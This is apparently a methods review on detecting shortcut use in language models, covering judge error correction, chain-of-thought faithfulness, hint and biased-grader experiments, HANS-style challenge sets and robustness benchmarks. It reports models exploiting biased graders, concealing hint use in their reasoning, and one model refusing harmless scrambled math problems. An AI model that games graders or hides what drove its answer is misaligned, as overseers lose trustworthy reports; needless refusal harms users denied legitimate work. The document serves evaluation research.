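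The sample wasn't random either. Ren and colleagues wanted enough hacks to study, so they chose 107 solutions that an earlier single judge had flagged and 193 that it hadn't. The experts' 35.2% therefore doesn't estimate how common hacks are in the full collection, and the panel's error rates don't carry over to it. In the sample, the panel falsely flagged 32 of 190 clean solutions, or 17%. At that rate, a model that never hacked would still have about 17% of its solutions flagged, yet only 12.3% of Kimi K3's were. The sample contains unusually many solutions that look suspicious to a judge, which inflates both the false-alarm rate and the share of hacks that the panel catches.

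For the earlier judge, there is a way around this. The experts confirmed 62.6% of the solutions it had flagged and found hacks among 20.7% of those it hadn't. The number of solutions chosen from each group doesn't distort these two shares. If the judge flags a share p of all solutions, the estimated true rate is

true rate = 0.626 × p + 0.207 × (1 − p)

If the judge flags 20% of solutions, this calculation gives an estimated hack rate of 29%, and most of the estimated hacks are in solutions that the judge passed. Ren and colleagues refined this calculation for each model and subject. For the three models whose solutions the experts had read, the estimated rate rose from 31% to about 37% in mathematics, from 13% to 22% in physics, and from 21% to 38% in chemistry.

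This is much better evidence of undercounting than the comparison of misses and false alarms. But it concerns the earlier judge and three models, while the main results come from the panel and eleven models. The formula also predicts overcounting once the judge flags more than about 36% of solutions. The panel flagged 50.3% of DeepSeek-V3.2's solutions and 60.4% of GPT-4.1's, and no expert labelled any of those. A model that hacks more would probably have a larger share of correct flags, so these rates may not be too high, but they aren't known to be lower bounds.

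### Counting a pattern with a model as judge

The same problem arises whenever a language model counts how often a pattern occurs. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe it for a system that measures how much of what Pinterest's users see breaks the site's rules. If θ is the true rate, r the share of real cases that the judge catches, and f the share of other cases that it falsely flags, then

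measured rate = rθ + f(1 − θ)

Suppose a judge catches 90% of real cases and falsely flags 5% of the rest. If the true rate is 50%, the measured rate is 47.5%, which is slightly too low. If the true rate is 2%, the measured rate is 6.7%, more than three times the true rate. When a pattern is rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false flags than correct ones, because there are so many other cases. With these error rates, the judge overcounts whenever the true rate is below a third.

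If r and f are known, one can solve the formula for the true rate:

θ = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, from 1978. It turns 6.7% back into 2%. But if the false-alarm rate were estimated at 6% instead of 5%, the result would be about 0.8%, so a small error in f changes the result a lot when the pattern is rare. Dobi and colleagues therefore estimate the error rates from a random part of the same sample they use for the measurement, rather than from whatever labelled examples are available.

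Correcting a model's count may need only a small number of human labels. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, used GPT-5.4 to decide whether two review comments were similar. The study checked the model on 164 labelled pairs, where it recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, and used these results to correct its count for 65,704 pairs. The calculation assumes that the error rates hold for all the other pairs, and its confidence intervals include the uncertainty from having so few labels.

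*Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, notes that when a judge has poor recall, a flag rate near zero gives almost no information about the true rate. If such a judge flags nothing, no formula can correct the estimate.

Comparing two models is riskier still, because the judge may make different errors on each. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large grade the answers that Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B gave to biology questions. Fiedler scored the judge by adding the share of right answers it accepted to the share of wrong answers it rejected, then subtracting 1, so a useless judge scores 0. Mistral Large scored 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. In this comparison, a correction that assumed the same error rates for both models could favor the wrong one with high confidence. Anyone who ranks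 models by how often they hack should therefore have people label solutions from each model.

### Does the trace show how the model reached its answer?

A judge of solution hacking only has to decide whether the written solution supports its answer. Inferring how the model reached that answer is a further step, because the model might have recalled the answer and then written a flawless derivation, or found it by sound steps it didn't write down.

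Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that a reasoning trace, also called a *chain of thought*, can't be trusted as an explanation without further tests. They call a trace *faithful* if it correctly describes what led to the answer, even if it doesn't describe every internal computation. To be faithful, the steps must affect the answer, the answer must depend on the stated reasoning and not on something else, and the trace must include every important cause. They also expect the steps to be sound, but less strictly, since a trace can accurately describe bad reasoning.

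Anthropic researchers studied the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. Part of the model used a kind of lookup table to estimate the sum of "something near 36" and something near 60, while other parts calculated it more exactly. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one, the method taught in school, and didn't mention the lookup table.

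This shows that a model's account of its own computation can be wrong. But the model wrote that account after answering, so it could not have influenced the answer. A reasoning trace written before the answer can influence it, because the trace is part of the model's input when it generates the answer.

Turpin and colleagues reordered the options in example questions so that the right one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position on new questions, but their explanations never mentioned it. Chen and colleagues later put a hint about the answer in the prompt. When the models used the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 only about 39%. So if a model's written reasoning doesn't mention a cue, that is very weak evidence that the model ignored it.

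Barez and colleagues also estimate how often researchers rely too much on traces. GPT-4o classified 1,000 papers about chain-of-thought reasoning and found that 21.7% made claims that depended on the traces being faithful. This count has the same weakness as the count of hacks. A person checked 100 of the papers at random and rejected ten that GPT-4o had counted. At that rate, nearly half of the 217 papers GPT-4o counted don't belong, and the true share is closer to 12% unless GPT-4o also missed some.

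Defenders of traces reply that a trace can help someone notice that a model is cheating even if it doesn't reveal everything. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that traces tend to be more faithful when the model needs them to solve the problem. If a calculation is too long for the model to do without writing it down, the written steps are part of how it gets the answer. But the same review cites evidence that models sometimes keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. Barez and colleagues accept that traces can be useful for monitoring and think the faithfulness of traces should be assessed task by task.

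To test whether a model's written reasoning, or trace, shows how it reached its answer, one can change the trace and see whether the answer changes. If it mostly doesn't, the trace is weak evidence of how the model got there, as *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) says. The test is imperfect because an edited trace may be unlike anything the model would write, and the model may respond to that strangeness. A faulty trace also doesn't prove that the model had no sound way of reaching the answer. For *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), researchers trained models on grade-school math solutions with some of the words scrambled. These models answered almost as accurately as models trained on clean solutions, although none of their traces passed a validity check.

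Reasoning traces are most useful for finding things to test. One model in the study of solution hacking had to derive the shape of a hanging elastic rope. It got stuck, wrote "let's recall known fact", and gave the shape from memory. A reviewer then has good reason to suspect recall, and can test that suspicion by changing the problem so that the remembered answer is wrong. The choices-only strategies that Balepur and colleagues identified from traces need similar tests.

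### Settling on an answer too early

Someone with access to a model's probabilities can look for shortcuts without relying on the content of its written reasoning. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, reasoned that a model's confidence in its answer should be high almost from the start if it takes the answer from a hint, but should rise gradually if it works the answer out.

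Their program, ConfLens, cuts a trace off after each step and inserts the markers that end the reasoning and begin the answer. It then looks at the model's probabilities for the next token:

confidence = Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of token i. The sum is 0 if the model is certain of one token and gets more negative as the model spreads its probability more evenly. ConfLens plots this value over the trace and scores the trace by the area under the curve, so early confidence gives a high score.

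The researchers created shortcuts in three ways, using math problems and questions about what a piece of code does:

- **Explicit hint.** The prompt says that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is a certain value, which is the right one.
- **Implicit hint.** The right answer appears without explanation, for example as the question's number. The model learns to use it during training that rewards right answers.
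- **Biased grader.** The grader used in training also accepts some wrong answers, such as any number divisible by 5 in the math problems.

For the two kinds of hint, they labelled a trace a shortcut if the model answered correctly with the hint and incorrectly without it. For the biased grader, they labelled a trace a shortcut if its answer satisfied that grader but not a fair one.

They compared ConfLens with TRACE, an earlier method that samples several answers at each cut, and with GPT-4o reading the trace. The table shows the results for Llama-3.2-3B, one of the three small models they tested. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen shortcut trace scores higher than a randomly chosen faithful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. F1 combines precision and recall.

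| Task and shortcut | ConfLens, AUROC | TRACE, AUROC | ConfLens, F1 | GPT-4o, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math, explicit hint | 0.827 | 0.808 | 0.794 | 0.658 |
| Math, implicit hint | 0.944 | 0.952 | 0.890 | 0.602 |
| Math, biased grader | 0.952 | 0.933 | 0.950 | 0.622 |
| Code, explicit hint | 0.684 | 0.627 | 0.671 | 0.601 |
| Code, implicit hint | 0.688 | 0.649 | 0.708 | 0.244 |
| Code, biased grader | 0.730 | 0.714 | 0.766 | 0.472 |

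ConfLens did about as well as TRACE on math and was roughly fifteen times faster. Both were much less reliable on code, perhaps because the answers are longer and ConfLens uses only the first token.

GPT-4o's poor results don't show that shortcuts are invisible in the text. It had to judge whether the response relied on information missing from the question, but its prompt contained only the response. A reader with the question might have done better. One trace labelled a shortcut, about a collection of mascots, is obviously wrong from the text alone. It gives 17/6 as approximately 3/7, then arrives at 60.

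A model can also be confident early without taking a shortcut. If the question is easy, the model will have high confidence in the correct answer from the start, and the reasoning it then writes is unnecessary. The experiment used only difficult math problems, so it provides little evidence of how many false alarms ConfLens would raise on an ordinary exam.

### Can removing a hint once classify a trace?

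The labels are a bigger problem for the two hint settings. Zhang, Liu and colleagues kept math problems that a similar model found hard but could sometimes solve. A model may well get such a problem right once and wrong the next time for no relevant reason.

Suppose a model ignores the hint and solves each problem 60% of the time. Of the traces that reach the right answer with the hint present, 40% will be followed by a wrong answer when the hint is removed. The rule would label all of these as shortcuts, although the hint had no effect. If the model solved each problem only 30% of the time, the rule would mislabel 70% of the correct traces. The rule can also miss shortcuts. If a model copies the hint on a problem it could have solved anyway, the rule would label the trace faithful.

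An example from Zhang, Liu and colleagues shows that removing a hint just once can be misleading. The problem asks how many of 93 students take only math, given that 70 take math, 54 take a language, and everyone takes at least one. With the implicit hint, the model correctly works out that 31 take both and that 70 − 31 = 39 take only math. Without the hint, it derives 39 again, then decides that 28 would be more typical of such problems and answers 28. Training on hints evidently damaged the model's behavior, since it looked outside the problem for an answer. But the trace labelled a shortcut contains a complete and valid derivation, which the model could still produce without the hint.

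Their example for explicit hints can't show any effect of removing the hint, because the output with the hint answers a question about mascots and the output without it answers one about overlapping rugs.

Repeating each question many times with and without the hint would solve part of this problem. If the model is right 90% of the time with the hint and 30% without it, and the hint never turns a right answer into a wrong one, then two thirds of the right answers with the hint depend on it:

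(0.9 − 0.3) / 0.9 = 0.67

This measures how much the hint affects answers to the question but doesn't identify which traces relied on it. ConfLens may detect early commitment, and its high scores on math suggest that its signal is related to the labels. However, an unknown share of those labels is wrong, so its accuracy at detecting shortcuts remains uncertain.

### Studying only the correct answers

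Looking for shortcuts behind right answers makes it tempting to set aside all the wrong ones. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, show that this can change the result. They gave models arithmetic problems with several linked steps, then changed an intermediate value and checked whether the model's answer changed to the new correct one. They counted this as a sign of faithful reasoning. These are the results for GLM-5.3 on 1,000 problems:

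| | Right after the change | Wrong after the change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answer right | 299 | 216 | 515 |
| Original answer wrong | 208 | 277 | 485 |
| Total | 507 | 493 | 1,000 |

The model passed the test on 50.7% of all problems, but on 58.1% of those it had originally answered correctly. In general, if A is 1 when the model passes the test and 0 otherwise, and C is 1 when its original answer is right and 0 otherwise, the gap is

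Δ = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

The covariance is the share of problems with both outcomes minus the share expected if the two were unrelated. For GLM-5.3, it is 0.299 − 0.507 × 0.515, or about 0.038. Dividing by 0.515 gives the gap of 7.4 percentage points. The gap is zero only if passing the test is uncorrelated with answering correctly.

Three other models that made some errors had gaps of 1.6, 2.4 and 6.0 points, though the first two could be due to chance. The gap arises partly because right answers come disproportionately from easier problems. For GLM-5.3, differences in the number of steps that could be changed accounted for 42.8% of the gap. Pan and Pan detected no use of shortcuts in these runs, so the gap doesn't measure shortcut reliance. However, their detector searched the traces, so it couldn't have found a shortcut that the model didn't mention.

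The test also has less to do with traces than its name implies. The model received each changed problem as a new task, so it passed by solving a second, similar problem. A model that solves one version is naturally more likely to solve the other. The formula holds regardless of what A measures, and Pan and Pan advise scoring all traces whenever possible.

In the study of solution hacking, the results depend heavily on which solutions are counted. The judges flagged 20.9% of all solutions by Claude Opus 4.7 and 38.2% of those by Claude Opus 4.8. Among right answers only, the rates were 21.2% and 23.7%. The newer model apparently took shortcuts much more often, but most of the additional ones led to wrong answers. The rate among right answers shows how much of a score comes from hacks, but measuring how often a model tries them requires including the wrong answers too.

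## Does a shortcut found in one dataset appear in other data and in newer models?

One person wrote all the questions in the invented exam. If that person tends to include a reason in each long wrong option, the model may be responding to the reasons rather than the length. Testing on held-out questions can't separate the two explanations, because the same person wrote those questions. Questions generated from one template and texts collected from one website raise the same problem. A pattern that holds across thousands of such examples may still be specific to one source.

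*When Benchmarks Mislead* (Haroon, 2026) gives an extreme example from fake news detection. In Ax-to-Grind, a dataset of about 10,000 Urdu news items, the real items average 35 words and the fake ones 117. The real items came from news sites, which tend to publish short dispatches, and the fake ones came from fact-checking portals and social media. Haroon trained XLM-RoBERTa, a small multilingual model, on a random 80% of the items, and it had an F1 of 0.929 on the rest. Haroon then tested the model on Notri-Fact, another Urdu dataset, where real and fake articles both average about 165 words. The model labeled 13,350 of the 13,388 articles fake.

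Haroon reports this result as a macro F1 of 0.005 (the average of the F1 scores for the two classes), which can't be right. Half of the articles are fake, so a model that calls nearly everything fake has an F1 of about 0.67 for that class. The 0.005 fits the F1 for real articles alone, and the accuracy must have been about 50%, no better than guessing.

Length could explain the collapse, since the average Notri-Fact article is longer than even the average fake item in the training data. But the datasets also differ in subject matter, with more politics in one and more cricket and film in the other. The collapse therefore shows that the model learned something specific to Ax-to-Grind, but not what it learned. A more direct test of length would be to cut the Notri-Fact articles to 35 words and check whether the model labels them real.

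A reviewer with several sources can form her hypothesis on some and test it on the others, without splitting any source between the two groups. She should calculate the cue effect separately for each source. If a length effect appears for only one exam author out of six, it probably has more to do with how that author writes than with length in general.

### Building a set in which the cue misleads

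A *challenge set* consists of examples in which following a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, made such sets by adding a cue to training data and reversing its pattern in test data. They inserted "honestly" into a larger share of Yelp reviews as the star rating rose, from none of the one-star reviews and a quarter of the two-star reviews to all of the five-star reviews. BERT, trained to predict the ratings, scored 63.4% on test reviews with the same pattern and 36.4% on reviews with the opposite pattern.

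In another version, each review began by naming the country or city where the reviewer had supposedly written it, and countries appeared with high ratings. The test reviews named only places absent from the training data, but reversing the pattern still lowered BERT's accuracy from 65.0% to 38.1%. BERT had evidently learned to distinguish countries from cities, not just memorized their names.

Cues that occur naturally take more work. The best-known challenge set for them is HANS, from McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. It tests three rules that a model might learn from MultiNLI, each of which says that a premise entails any hypothesis of a certain form:

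| Form of the hypothesis | Example where the rule fails | MultiNLI examples that fit the rule | MultiNLI examples that contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only words from the premise | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 | 261 |
| Is an unbroken stretch of the premise | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 1,274 | 72 |
| Is a complete phrase or clause of the premise | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 1,004 | 58 |

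For each rule, McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence templates where the rule gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. They filled each template with different words to make 1,000 examples, 30,000 in total. Four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, were almost always right when the rule was right, but mostly scored below 10% when it was wrong, compared with 50% for guessing.

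The difficulty of the sentences doesn't explain the result. Crowd workers got 76% of a sample right, less than people usually score on MultiNLI. But they did about equally well whether the hypothesis followed (75%) or not (77%), while the models made almost all their errors in one of those two cases.

Sentences from one template differ mainly in their nouns, so a thousand of them are close to a single example. BERT's results varied greatly between templates for the same rule. It scored 39% on sentences like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist", which doesn't imply that the actor saw the doctor, and 0% when the hypothesis swapped subject and object. The evidence against each rule therefore comes from five kinds of sentence, and the 5,000 sentences should not be counted as independent tests.

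### Leaving out whole templates

McCoy and colleagues also retrained the models with 30,000 extra examples built from the HANS templates but using different sentences from those in HANS. Most of the models then did very well on HANS. They might have stopped relying on the faulty rules, or just learned the right answer for each template. To find out which, the researchers left some templates out of the extra training data and tested the models on those.

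BERT handled some of the unfamiliar templates well, such as sentences that open with an adverb like "certainly" or "probably". But it scored 0% on passive sentences that do entail the hypothesis. The extra data had included only passives that don't, so BERT had probably replaced its old shortcut with a new one, answering "not entailed" to every passive. A random split of the HANS sentences would have hidden this, because every template would have appeared in both the training and test sets.

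The retrained BERT also improved on a separate dataset with different vocabulary and sentence types, which tests comparisons such as whether one animal is nastier than another. It improved greatly on short sentences and modestly on long ones.

### From BERT to chat models

A result for one model can't be assumed to hold for another, since even BERT and RoBERTa picked up different cues from the same data. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested eight chat models on Shortcut Suite, which includes examples from HANS and three tests made from MultiNLI examples. One test added an irrelevant true statement containing a negation, such as "and green is not red", to the end of the hypothesis. Another repeated filler like "red is red" five times, and the third rewrote premises in the style of the Bible.

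The table gives the models' percent accuracy when they answered directly, without first seeing solved examples. The three HANS columns include only examples where the rule fails.

| Model | Ordinary MultiNLI | Same words | Unbroken stretch | Phrase or clause | Added negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85.6 | 100.0 | 73.5 | 80.0 | 54.3 |
| Gemini-Pro | 76.2 | 97.7 | 48.6 | 47.2 | 53.1 |
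| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.7 | 83.8 | 58.3 | 40.2 | 39.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 49.4 | 96.2 | 73.9 | 75.9 | 38.1 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-7B | 42.1 | 40.0 | 46.4 | 25.4 | 37.7 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-13B | 54.3 | 42.2 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 54.6 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-70B | 57.7 | 40.7 | 53.8 | 34.9 | 52.4 |

GPT-4 made no mistakes on the word-overlap examples that BERT had failed, but it still made errors on examples testing the other two rules. LLaMA2-Chat-13B scored 95.9% where the clause rule works and 0.8% where it fails. This gap could come from reliance on the rule or from a general preference for "entailment", which the model also showed on ordinary MultiNLI examples. Every example in HANS fits one of the rules, so a model that answered "entailment" to everything would produce the same pattern without using any rule. Examples that lack the cue are needed to separate the two explanations.

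Yuan and colleagues conclude that larger models are more likely to use shortcuts when they answer directly. Their LLaMA2 results support this only for prompts with three solved examples. With those prompts, the 70B model scored at most 3.6% on each of the three HANS columns, while the 7B model scored between 33% and 75%. Without solved examples, the 70B model did better than the 7B model on all three. Step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4's score from 80% to 94% on examples where the clause rule fails, but lowered it from 73.5% to 61.3% on examples where the unbroken-stretch rule fails.

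The negation test lowered GPT-4's accuracy by 31 points, but repeated filler without negation lowered it by 18, so part of the loss may come from the strangeness of the text. GPT-4 also answered "contradiction" more often when the negation was added, which is better evidence of a shortcut.

### New sentences for newer models

By 2026, a model that did well or badly on MultiNLI might simply have seen its examples in training. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, examined this possibility in November 2026 by removing all the nouns from NLI examples. They compared MultiNLI with ANLI, a dataset whose writers had to fool a strong model and so left fewer giveaways. Their measure is the share of above-chance performance that a model keeps:

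share kept = (accuracy without nouns − chance) / (normal accuracy − chance)

With three labels, chance is one third, so a model that falls from 90% to 70% keeps about 65%.

| Model | Kept on MultiNLI (%) | Kept on ANLI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 32B | 70 | 19 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68 | 14 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 56 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 25 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47 | 25 |
| Grok 4.7 (with reasoning) | 43 | 38 |
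| Mistral Large 3 | 36 | 23 |

Memorisation is a poor explanation for the gap between the datasets. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched the public training text of OLMo 2, an earlier model in the OLMo family, and found 72% and 71% of the premises from ANLI's first two rounds but only 21% of those from MultiNLI. They also compared examples whose premises appeared in that text with those whose premises didn't. Seven of the 80 comparisons showed a significant difference, some in each direction, and about four would be expected by chance.

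The researchers then made 368 new examples from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two language models that were not being tested wrote the hypotheses. For some, they followed MultiNLI's original instructions and imitated its examples. For others, they had to avoid known giveaways such as negation in contradictions. Volunteers checked the labels. When the researchers removed nouns, all eight tested models kept more of their performance on the MultiNLI-style examples than on the others. This difference reversed when the researchers instead removed function words such as "not", as expected if those words carry the cues.

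Because the examples are new, memorised test questions can't explain the results. But removing nouns, like other partial-input tests, doesn't show how much a model relies on the remaining words when it sees the whole sentence. The examples that contain the cues also deliberately imitate MultiNLI, so they are weak evidence about ordinary text.

Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, kept nearly as much on ANLI as on MultiNLI. Its 43% on MultiNLI is within the range of the other models, and it differs from them in its higher figure on ANLI, so this result doesn't show that reasoning removes the reliance on cues. Perhaps Grok was better at working out the missing nouns. Its results come from only 400 examples per dataset.

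Removing nouns also made several models favor one answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 87% of the MultiNLI examples without nouns, compared with 52% normally. By plain accuracy, it kept only 22% of its performance. The 49% in the table comes from subtracting each label's average score before picking the highest, which removes a constant preference for one label. Grok and Mistral Large 3 don't provide label scores, so their figures use plain accuracy and may be too low.

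### When a new test set shares the old shortcut

Researchers often test a model on an *out-of-distribution* dataset, one from a different source than the training data. This can expose a shortcut only if the cue the model relies on no longer predicts the right answer in the new dataset.

In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) examined ten models that answer a question by picking words from a passage, all trained on the SQuAD dataset. They ranked the models by accuracy on each of five other datasets, then by reliance on five known shortcuts, such as choosing an answer near the question's words in the passage. To measure reliance on a shortcut, they split SQuAD's validation questions into those the shortcut can solve and those it can't, and calculated the relative drop in accuracy from the first group to the second. Part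 of that drop may occur because the second group's questions are harder, but this matters less for a ranking, since every model answered the same questions.

Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The researchers also trained RoBERTa-Large on each dataset and measured its reliance on the SQuAD shortcuts:

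| Dataset | Agreement with the ranking by reliance (τ) | Accuracy drop after training on this dataset (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 15.3 |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 2.8 |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.1 |
| SQuAD itself | 0.70 | 3.2 |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.2 |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 3.2 |

A τ of 0.09 means that ranking the models on NaturalQuestions put only about 55% of pairs in the same order as ranking them by reliance on shortcuts. SQuAD was a better basis for choosing the model least reliant on shortcuts. The top model on NaturalQuestions or NewsQA could have 23% more average reliance than the least reliant model. With only ten models, the differences between the four highest values of τ are too small to interpret.

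The last column is evidence that the datasets share shortcuts. RoBERTa-Large relied on SQuAD's shortcuts after training on any of the other datasets. It relied on them about five times as much after training on TriviaQA or SearchQA as after training on SQuAD itself. Yet TriviaQA was also the best dataset for ranking models by how much they rely on shortcuts. So a test set can share shortcuts with other datasets and still be useful for comparing models, and shared shortcuts can't be the whole reason NaturalQuestions did badly. Štefánik and colleagues suspect its unusual format.

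*Think Twice* (Mikula et al., 2024) found that methods for reducing shortcut use improved scores on other question-answering datasets by more than the measured fall in reliance could explain. A better score on new data therefore does not prove that a model has stopped using a shortcut. Before using a second exam to test whether a model relies on answer length, the reviewer should count how often that exam's longest option is right. If its author also makes the right answers longer, a model that picks long options will do well on both exams.

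### Sentence structure as a cue

The cues so far were words, lengths or overlaps. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, studied a subtler one, the order of the parts of speech in a prompt. If geography questions in the training data usually have one grammatical pattern, a model may take the pattern as a sign of geography and pay less attention to the words. The researchers test this with five versions of each prompt:

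| Version | Example | Same structure | Same meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Where is Paris located? | Yes | Yes |
| Synonym | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | Yes | Yes |
| Antonym | Where is Paris undefined? | Yes | No |
| Disfluent | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | Yes | No |
| Paraphrase | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | No | Yes |

They set two necessary conditions for reliance on structure. The model must do well on prompts that keep the meaning, and its performance must fall sharply when a structure it learned in one subject area appears in another. They also expect such a model to keep giving the usual answer when the antonym or disfluent version makes no sense.

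In a controlled test, they trained OLMo-2 models on 21,606 prompts about facts from Wikipedia, using one structure for each type of fact. The table shows the percentage of right answers when prompts used the structure the model had learned for that type of fact, and when they used one from another subject area.

| Version | 1B model | 7B model | 13B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 93 → 42 | 92 → 51 | 94 → 40 |
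| Synonym | 91 → 40 | 91 → 43 | 93 → 42 |
| Antonym | 90 → 41 | 90 → 49 | 93 → 56 |
| Disfluent | 24 → 25 | 22 → 27 | 13 → 24 |
| Paraphrase | 53 → 44 | 75 → 63 | 84 → 50 |

The models did as well with antonyms as with synonyms, so they were largely ignoring the meaning of those words. Larger models were no less affected. But random words in the same structure ruined their performance, so structure alone was not enough. A model that answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" isn't typical of these results.

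The wording of the training prompts also makes the result harder to interpret. Shaib and colleagues deliberately used neutral prompts that stated only that one thing has an association with another. Apart from the name in the prompt, the structure was then often the only clue to the intended fact. The experiment shows that models can learn to link structure with subject area, but it is weaker evidence that they prefer structure when the wording makes the question clear.

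The results for existing models are mixed. When the structure was unfamiliar, accuracy with synonyms on a tweet sentiment task fell from 85% to 48% for OLMo-2-7B, from 69% to 36% for GPT-4o and from 100% to 44% for GPT-4o-mini, but stayed at 33% for Llama-4-Maverick. On an NLI task, GPT-4o scored 44% with synonyms but 89% with antonyms or random words, even when the structure was familiar. GPT-4o therefore didn't meet the condition that the model do well on prompts with the original meaning.

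The test's method for classifying structures as familiar is also a problem. Researchers can't see most models' training data, so Shaib and colleagues count a structure as familiar for a given example if the model answers the exact version correctly, and unfamiliar if not. A model will do worse on slight rewordings of prompts it has just failed than on rewordings of prompts it answered correctly, whatever the reason for the failure. Some of the measured drop would therefore appear in any model whose answers vary with wording.

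Shaib and colleagues call the GPT-4o and Llama-4 results speculative because they can't confirm that these models were trained on the data in question. They did not test reasoning models.

### Are current models still fragile?

Two papers from 2026 seem to disagree about how well models cope with changes that shouldn't matter. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) transformed problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, in 13 ways. For example, they reversed words, mixed two problems together letter by letter, or wrote the text in a zigzag across a grid. They told the model how to undo each change. Average accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 47% for the open model Qwen3-30B and 53% for Nemotron-7B.

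Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, used a much easier problem. Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the model is asked how many sisters Alice's brother has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. GPT-4 averaged 48% across prompts, but it was right almost every time with some values of N and M and almost never with others. The models usually answered correctly when asked for the total number of girls, which is also M + 1, so they could do the arithmetic and identify Alice as a girl.

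Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of models. Nezhurina and colleagues tested models from 2025 and earlier. Among the reasoning models they tested, DeepSeek-R1 and several smaller open models still gave very uneven results on a version of the problem about friends, but OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini varied only a little. Golikov and colleagues also found the leading closed models steadier than the open ones. A version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs did badly in both studies, scoring 54% on the problem about friends and 0% on some of the scrambled AIME problems.

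The changes also differ, because changing the numbers makes a recalled answer wrong, while scrambling a problem leaves its answer the same. A model that has seen the AIME problem before might therefore recognise it after decoding a few words and recall the answer. Nezhurina and colleagues found signs that familiarity with a problem affects performance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a month after they published the Alice problem, solved it almost perfectly but did far worse on a similar, unpublished problem with both Alice and Bob. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern after they trained it on examples of the original problem. They acknowledge a related weakness in their own test, which consists of a few templates with four to six sets of numbers each.

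The studies also measure different things. Golikov and colleagues report the average drop, which can hide large changes on individual questions, as it did for GPT-5.4 in the earlier test with meaningless strings. GPT-5.4 ran with little or no reasoning in that test and at the highest reasoning setting in this one, so its 3% drop may reflect real stability, but the average alone can't confirm that.

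Neither study identifies a shortcut, because accuracy can also fall when a model refuses to answer or fails to decode the text, without any cue drawing it towards a particular answer. Claude 4.6 Opus had an average drop of 52% on the scrambled problems, mostly because it refused to answer them, perhaps taking them for attempts to get around its safety rules. Nemotron-7B got none of the problems laid out around a rectangle right. It wrote an average of 27,000 tokens on them, and any answer that reached the 32,000-token limit counted as wrong.

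For the Alice problem, a shortcut hypothesis would have to predict which wrong number the model gives. For example, the model might repeat the number of sisters stated in the problem without counting Alice herself. Nezhurina and colleagues found that wrong answers cluster on certain numbers. Someone could test this hypothesis by naming the sisters instead of giving their number, so that the model has no sister count to copy, and checking whether it still leaves Alice out.
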